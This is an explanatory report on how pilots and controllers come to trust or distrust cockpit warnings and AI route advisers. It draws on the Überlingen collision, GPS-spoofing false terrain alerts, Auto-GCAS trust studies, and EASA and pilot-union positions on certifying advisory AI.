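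### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 converged at 36,000 feet and collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Distrust learned from false alarms does not explain the collision. According to Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, the controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend at 21:34:49, in the last minute before the collision. He finished seven seconds later, just as TCAS issued a "climb" advisory in the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory in the Boeing.

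The Tupolev's pilots had already started to descend. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS called for a climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion. The Boeing's TCAS called for a descent and its crew complied within two seconds, so both aircraft descended and collided.

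Neither pilot at the Tupolev's controls had practical experience of following a real advisory. Their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and in 2002 the commander had made only 12 flights, and the instructor four, in regions that required the system. Their manual was ambiguous because it described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. Its heading for the response to an advisory was "recommendation to the crew", and it instructed pilots to make contact with the other aircraft before following one. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU also found the international rules ambiguous.

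The pilots needed a rule for which source took priority. TCAS can have priority because it measures the other aircraft's position directly and coordinates both aircraft's escape maneuvers. A captain whose tablet and dispatcher recommend different airports is in a similar position, though usually with more time. But airlines could not simply rank one above the other, because either may have information that the other lacks.

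### False terrain warnings from satellite interference

Since 2023, false terrain warnings have become common again on some routes. Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones that make the receiver calculate a false position. EGPWS then compares that position with its map and may warn of a mountain that isn't there. In AFP's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, Boeing 777 pilot Thierry Oriol described alarms calling for a full-power climb while the aircraft was in cruise.

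There is no known public count of these warnings. In findings published in 2024, OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, called their number "astounding" but gave no figure. It reported a 500% increase in spoofing, and 70% of 2,000 flight crew members rated their safety concern as very high or extreme, according to RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024).

OPSGROUP's *400% increase in GPS spoofing* reports that some alerts come hours after the spoofing. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) says the terrain system may not work correctly even after the satellite signal returns. A crew spoofed over the Black Sea could therefore have an unreliable terrain warning system when it later descends towards an airport among mountains. OPSGROUP warned of an "increasing normalization of risk".

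Crews have trusted cockpit warnings both too much and too little. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported in July 2024 that some pilots had reacted to false warnings with steep climbs they had not coordinated with controllers, which can bring them too close to aircraft above. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that preflight briefings sometimes told pilots to switch off certain features or ignore false "pull up" commands.

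OPSGROUP gave narrower advice in its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). If the operator has an approved procedure, crews can inhibit the look-ahead function of EGPWS to prevent false alerts at cruising altitude. This fits the earlier formula, because an airliner that is really at 35,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth, so h is zero. On the approach h is no longer zero, and a crew that has spent the cruise dismissing alarms must take the same alarms seriously. A crew that inhibited the function must also remember to switch it back on.

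AIN's *EASA Updates GNSS Interference Advice* (2023) reports that EASA's November 2023 bulletin listed false "pull up" alerts among the effects of interference but did not treat the problem as a formal "unsafe condition". In the 2024 revision, *SIB 2022-02R3*, EASA warned that repeated disruption could overload or confuse crews and controllers. The agency also judged spoofing riskier than jamming because it is harder to detect and can affect several systems at once.

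The current revision, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 3, 2026), adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers and covers electronic flight bags, the tablets on which many route advisers run (EASA, 2026). Its recommendations are not mandatory. EASA has also called for technical work to reduce false terrain warnings, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA publishes plan to mitigate risks posed by GNSS interference*.

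RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025) reports that a Supernova Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv had a double GPS failure and a "pull up" warning in July 2025. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) describes such warnings on routes near the Iran war, the Baltic and the Black Sea. OPSGROUP feared that a crew made sceptical by spoofing would ignore a true terrain warning, but no accident is yet known to have happened this way.

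Spoofing could affect a route adviser less noticeably. An adviser that gets the aircraft's position from the same receiver would rank airports by their distance from a false position, and the ranking might change whenever that position jumped. No alarm would sound, and the crew might see only a list of airports in an odd order.

### Controllers who did not stop listening

Psychologists call it the "cry wolf" effect when false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond late. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the largest test in aviation, did not find this effect. The researchers examined radar data from five US control centres on 497 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. They judged whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how long that took.

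The study classified 47% of the alerts as false. But controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss more true ones, respond to them later or let more aircraft get too close to each other. The study compared only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect. The response data also show that controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, which helps explain why they coped.

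Those controllers were already watching the traffic, so they could see for themselves whether an alert was true. A pilot in cloud cannot see the terrain to check a warning about it. Pilots choosing an airport fall somewhere between these two cases. Those who keep track of the surrounding airports throughout the flight, like the Munich pilots who had already settled on Casablanca, may tolerate more bad proposals than pilots who first see the software in an emergency.

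Other counts of false alerts are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. The method therefore cannot settle whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones.

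False alerts can be far more common than at the centres Wickens and colleagues studied, where about half the alerts were true. At a centre in West Africa, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The accompanying conference paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), argues that frequent false alerts might lead controllers to disregard the system, particularly when other alarms make the same sound. The finding by Wickens and colleagues therefore gives little reassurance about a centre like this one.

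### A system built to avoid nuisance

Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote that US Air Force fighter pilots quickly learned to "tune out" ground-collision warnings, or switched the systems off, because of false alarms. Crashes into terrain were still the service's main cause of aircraft losses.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), now in service on the F-16, takes control when a crash is imminent. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Unlike a warning, it can save a pilot who has lost consciousness. Pilots can turn it off, so it helps only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

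*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot and must avoid collisions. Ranking nuisance avoidance above ground avoidance makes sense given how pilots had treated the earlier systems.

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, engineers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers measured the time between the moment when a recovery would no longer annoy a pilot and the last moment when a maximum pull-up would still clear the ground, which they call the nuisance budget. If the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) acts only within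 this interval, a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up already.

Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move together as the manoeuvre approaches, so it does not come as a surprise. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the arrowheads and the familiar manoeuvre. However, they had seen the system work many times, so their trust is weak evidence of how much a squadron receiving it for the first time would trust it.

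A later study of ordinary F-16 pilots fills that gap. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported its first year, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarized all three years. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
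|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The first year looked like the start of the four-step sequence. The system made many errors, pilots knew little about it, and some units flew with it turned off. Trust then rose, even though a new kind of nuisance activation appeared in the second year. Pilots wanted to know what had caused the errors, and by the third year a fix for the new nuisance activations was on its way.

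Lyons gives much of the credit to stories of pilots the system had saved, especially a video of one student's rescue. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* reports four pilots saved since 2014. Such vivid successes may outweigh many small annoyances. The earlier model of trust does not allow for this because it gives every success the same weight.

The slides include no trust scores. The samples also shrank by almost half, so sceptics may have dropped out, but a great many would have had to leave to turn a divided group into one with universal trust.

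### One trained response or a choice

Crews were slow to respond to GPWS warnings, and the remedy was to stop them from checking the warnings first. The NTSB wrote in its 1981 letter that crews should analyse most situations before they act, but that the danger of hitting the ground demands an instant response. This exception works because the right response is nearly always full thrust and a steep climb, which is safe almost anywhere, even if the warning was false.

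A route recommendation involves a choice between several airports, and the best one depends on facts the software may lack. Pilots trained to follow the software on reflex would have flown between the two storms in the 1994 experiment and joined the queue at Hanover. A 15-second delay is dangerous after a "pull up" warning but makes little difference in most diversions. The slow responses of the 1970s therefore show that false alarms can lead crews to verify warnings before acting, but they do not show that verifying a route is a mistake.

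Successes are also easier to see with terrain systems. After an Auto-GCAS recovery, a squadron can watch a video of the aircraft diving at the ground and pulling out, whereas good diversion advice ends in an ordinary landing. An airline could run the software on past diversions to show pilots what it would have proposed, though this would be less persuasive than video of a recovery.

The nuisance budget works well in a fighter because Auto-GCAS can wait until the last second and still climb away from the ground. It is difficult to copy in a route adviser because the aircraft passes airports and burns fuel while the adviser waits. An adviser that waited until any pilot would agree with it would rarely annoy anyone, but on a flight like Hapag-Lloyd's to Vienna it might propose a diversion only after the crew had passed the last airport they could reach.

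## What regulators and pilot unions ask of cockpit AI

Certifiers can test a route adviser's software before it flies, or pilots can check each recommendation in the air. The pilots in the Munich interviews wanted the testing done beforehand. EASA, the European regulator, divides the checking between certifiers and pilots. The pilots' associations want strict certification and also want pilots to keep challenging the software's proposals.

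### How much authority the software has

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, known as Issue 02, describes the evidence the agency expects to ask for before it approves machine-learning software. The paper is not binding. It sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The human, with sharper information | A better display of nearby traffic |
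| 1B | The human, with help in choosing | The best diversion or route |
| 2A | The software does set tasks, and the human can override it | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | The human and the software share a goal and divide the tasks as they go | A virtual copilot |
| 3A | The software, with a human who can step in | One person on the ground managing several drones |
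| 3B | The software alone | A fully autonomous flight |

A diversion adviser belongs to Level 1B. The pilot makes every decision and carries out every action, so EASA considers accountability unchanged. But a pilot can have full authority and still accept a proposal without much thought, as six of eight Munich pilots did with Hanover. EASA warns of such complacency and overreliance in its notes on another Level 1B system, which suggests radio frequencies. EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

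Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so it would not cover the Munich assistant's hand-tuned formula, even though that kind of formula can produce inconsistent advice and overreliance. EASA also says it will not at first accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest assurance levels, which are for the most safety-critical functions.

### The state of the rules

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comment closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is supposed to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until August 12. The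 draft adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI.

Developers are already building for these rules. Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was a finalist in a contest at EASA's September conference. It is designed to help crews organize information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

The US regulator, the FAA, supports bringing AI into aviation and plans to use it in air traffic control by 2028, according to *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026). This general support does not settle how much a crew should check an AI's recommendations. Existing US rules on how captains and dispatchers share decisions would still apply to a flight with an AI adviser.

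### Advice that keeps changing

An adviser can be right on average and still change its recommendation from one minute to the next. In the worked example, two more knots of crosswind changed the recommendation from airport A to airport B. The table shows which objectives in Issue 02 would catch this instability if they applied to that software.

| Objective | What it covers | Would it catch the switch? |
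|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the software does on test data | No, both recommendations were correct when the software made them |
| Operating domain | Whether the inputs are within the software's design limits | No, 16 knots is an ordinary crosswind |
| Stability | Whether small changes in the inputs disturb the output | Yes, if a test falls close to a tie |
| Confidence | How certain the output is | Only if the figure reflects the gap between first and second choice |
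| Explanation | How the software reached its result | No, but the pilot could see the reason for the switch |
| Recording | The sequence of inputs and outputs | Yes, after the flight, if someone looks for it |

Under its stability objective, EASA wants developers to verify that the output stays stable when the inputs fluctuate as they would in service, for example because of sensor noise. Developers have to do this in both normal and unusual conditions, first for the trained model and then for the version that runs on the aircraft.

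Developers might miss the switch, depending on which wind speeds they test. In the worked example, A and B tie at a crosswind of 15.5 knots, so varying the wind by one knot either side of 15 would change the recommendation, but doing the same around 14 would not. Such ties can occur in ordinary weather, wherever two airports are about equally good, so developers would have to search for them. The objective also gives no figure for how much an output may change. Banning switches altogether would be unreasonable, because the software has to respond when the weather gets worse.

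Counting how often the recommendation changes would be more useful. Suppose the crosswind at A stays near 15.5 knots, and each new report is equally likely to be slightly above or below that value. Six reports will then produce two or three changes on average, even though the software applies its formula correctly every time. A limit on changes per hour would catch this.

The stability tests EASA suggests vary the input, but a language model can give different answers to an identical question, so it needs another kind of test. Issue 02 leaves language models for later. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the draft Issue 03, reports that the draft includes them. It also reports that the draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. Alaska Airlines did something similar with NASA's planner. During shadow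 operations, an airline could count how often the system's recommendations switch, before the switches reduce pilots' trust in the software.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that, under its proposed rules, certified systems may not keep learning while in operation. Developers would train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This would remove another source of inconsistency, because an adviser's response to the same situation would change only after an update. After an update, though, some of what pilots had learned about its weaknesses might no longer be true.

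### What EASA expects of the pilot

EASA wants cockpit AI to explain its recommendations so that the pilot can judge whether they are appropriate. The explanations might include the weight of each factor or the source of the data. In EASA's example, one pilot in a crew needs to know which weather source the other used, because sources can differ. The same information would help a captain and a dispatcher whose screens show different recommended airports.

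EASA says a detailed explanation can impose "a significant cognitive cost", while a very short one may leave the pilot without enough understanding. Developers have to balance the two according to the task, the situation, the pilot's expertise and how much pilots trust the system. EASA expects pilots with little trust to ask for more detail. If that is right, lost trust adds work each time a pilot consults the software. EASA also warns that poor reliability and bad experiences can lead a user to turn a system off. It thus anticipates both the extra checking and the disuse in the four-step sequence, although it cites no case of either.

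When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens. The pilot then has to rely on what they learned in training about how the system works, which EASA calls latent explainability. In a cabin fire, this leaves most of the validation to the people who certified the software and trained the crew.

EASA wants the software to help pilots decide when to check it, by giving a confidence level for each output and monitoring whether its inputs are within its design limits. Pilot training must include procedures for responding to both. At Level 2, the software must also prompt the pilot to cross-check any decision it takes that procedures require someone to validate. Level 1B software, which advises the pilot, has no such requirement, presumably because the pilot makes the decision. Issue 02 has separate guidance on managing workload and errors.

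### The case made by the pilots' associations

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, set out their position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They argue that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome of a decision, pilots need matching control over the system and an understanding of how it works. The associations want AI certified to the same standard as any other aircraft system. They consider "black box" software, whose reasoning nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board.

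In their view, trust should result from transparency, certification, training and understanding. They say pilots should trust each system only as much as its abilities and limits justify, which includes "challenging or pressure testing AI outputs as necessary". They object to regulators' interest in creating trust, and say that fostering it "as a branding exercise" will make a system less effective and less safe.

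A good argument for that objection is that a campaign to raise confidence does not make the software more reliable, so it helps only if pilots trusted the software too little to begin with. Otherwise it makes them check less, even where the software is weakest. The explanation in the Cameron University experiment carried the same risk. EASA lists "enabling trust by end users" among its challenges, but it mostly proposes to do this through testing, explanation and good design, so its position is closer to the associations' than their wording suggests.

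The associations also say that an AI system should present options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected those options and how confident it is in each. Presenting options may protect pilots less than it seems to, because most of the Munich pilots who saw recommendations took the top one. A ranked list can therefore work much like a single recommendation.

They also worry that if sharing decisions with software makes it unclear who is liable, pilots might act to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. One of the interviewed pilots had already thought of showing a judge a screenshot. Halldale reports that the ECA opposes rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. This objection applies mainly to Levels 2 and 3, since a Level 1B adviser leaves the decision to the pilot.

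Monitoring in service is a more practical source of conflict. EASA wants recordings detailed enough to reveal trends and problems in how people use a system. An airline could use them to find out whether crews consult an AI adviser less after it has changed its recommendation several times, which none of the airline trials established. But the recordings also show what individual pilots did, and ECA and IFALPA accept flight data monitoring on condition that it is confidential and serves only safety. They want pilots' collective consent, and a share of the commercial value, before anyone uses the data to develop AI. Without an agreement, airlines might never collect the best evidence about lost trust.

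### Checking everything or relying on the certificate

If pilots had to challenge every recommendation, they would be doing the work that the software was meant to remove. A certificate, on the other hand, may lead pilots to stop checking. The table compares the possibilities for 1,000 recommendations. It assumes, as before, that a recommendation takes 20 seconds to read and 240 seconds to check, and that a check catches 60% of bad ones. All the figures are illustrative.

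| Arrangement | Average time | Bad recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% are bad, pilot checks none | 20 s | 50 |
| 5% are bad, pilot checks all | 260 s | 20 |
| 5% are bad, pilot checks the 20% with low confidence, which include 70% of the bad ones | 68 s | 29 |
| The same, but the confidence figure is no better than chance | 68 s | 44 |
| 1% are bad, pilot checks none | 20 s | 10 |

On these numbers, a certifier who gets the error rate below 2% prevents more mistakes than a pilot who checks every recommendation, without taking any of the crew's time. This supports the view of the interviewed pilots who wanted a guarantee. However, the rate may not hold in emergencies, which are rare and differ from one another, so the certifier may have little data on them.

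Checking only the doubtful recommendations works only if the software's confidence is low when it is wrong. This approach could have failed in the Hanover case, because a confidence level based on the Munich assistant's data might have been high even though the data left out traffic.

EASA has stated a rule for AI tools that approved organizations use in their own work, which is a different case from cockpit AI. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Few pilots' checks would count as independent under that rule. In the 1994 experiment, for example, pilots judged the route between the two storms using the same forecast as the computer.

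EASA asks for both assurance before the flight and explanations during it from AI systems that advise pilots, and leaves much of the balance between the two to the developer. It treats overreliance as a design problem. Waller writes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that the agency has moved overreliance from its ethics assessment to its human-factors guidance.

ECA and IFALPA ask pilots to challenge outputs "as necessary", but they give no rule for when a challenge is necessary or how much time it may take. Crews could more easily judge when to challenge an output if the certifier listed what the software leaves out and the display showed the relevant omissions beside each airport. They could then ask a controller about one missing item, which takes far less time than redoing the whole decision.
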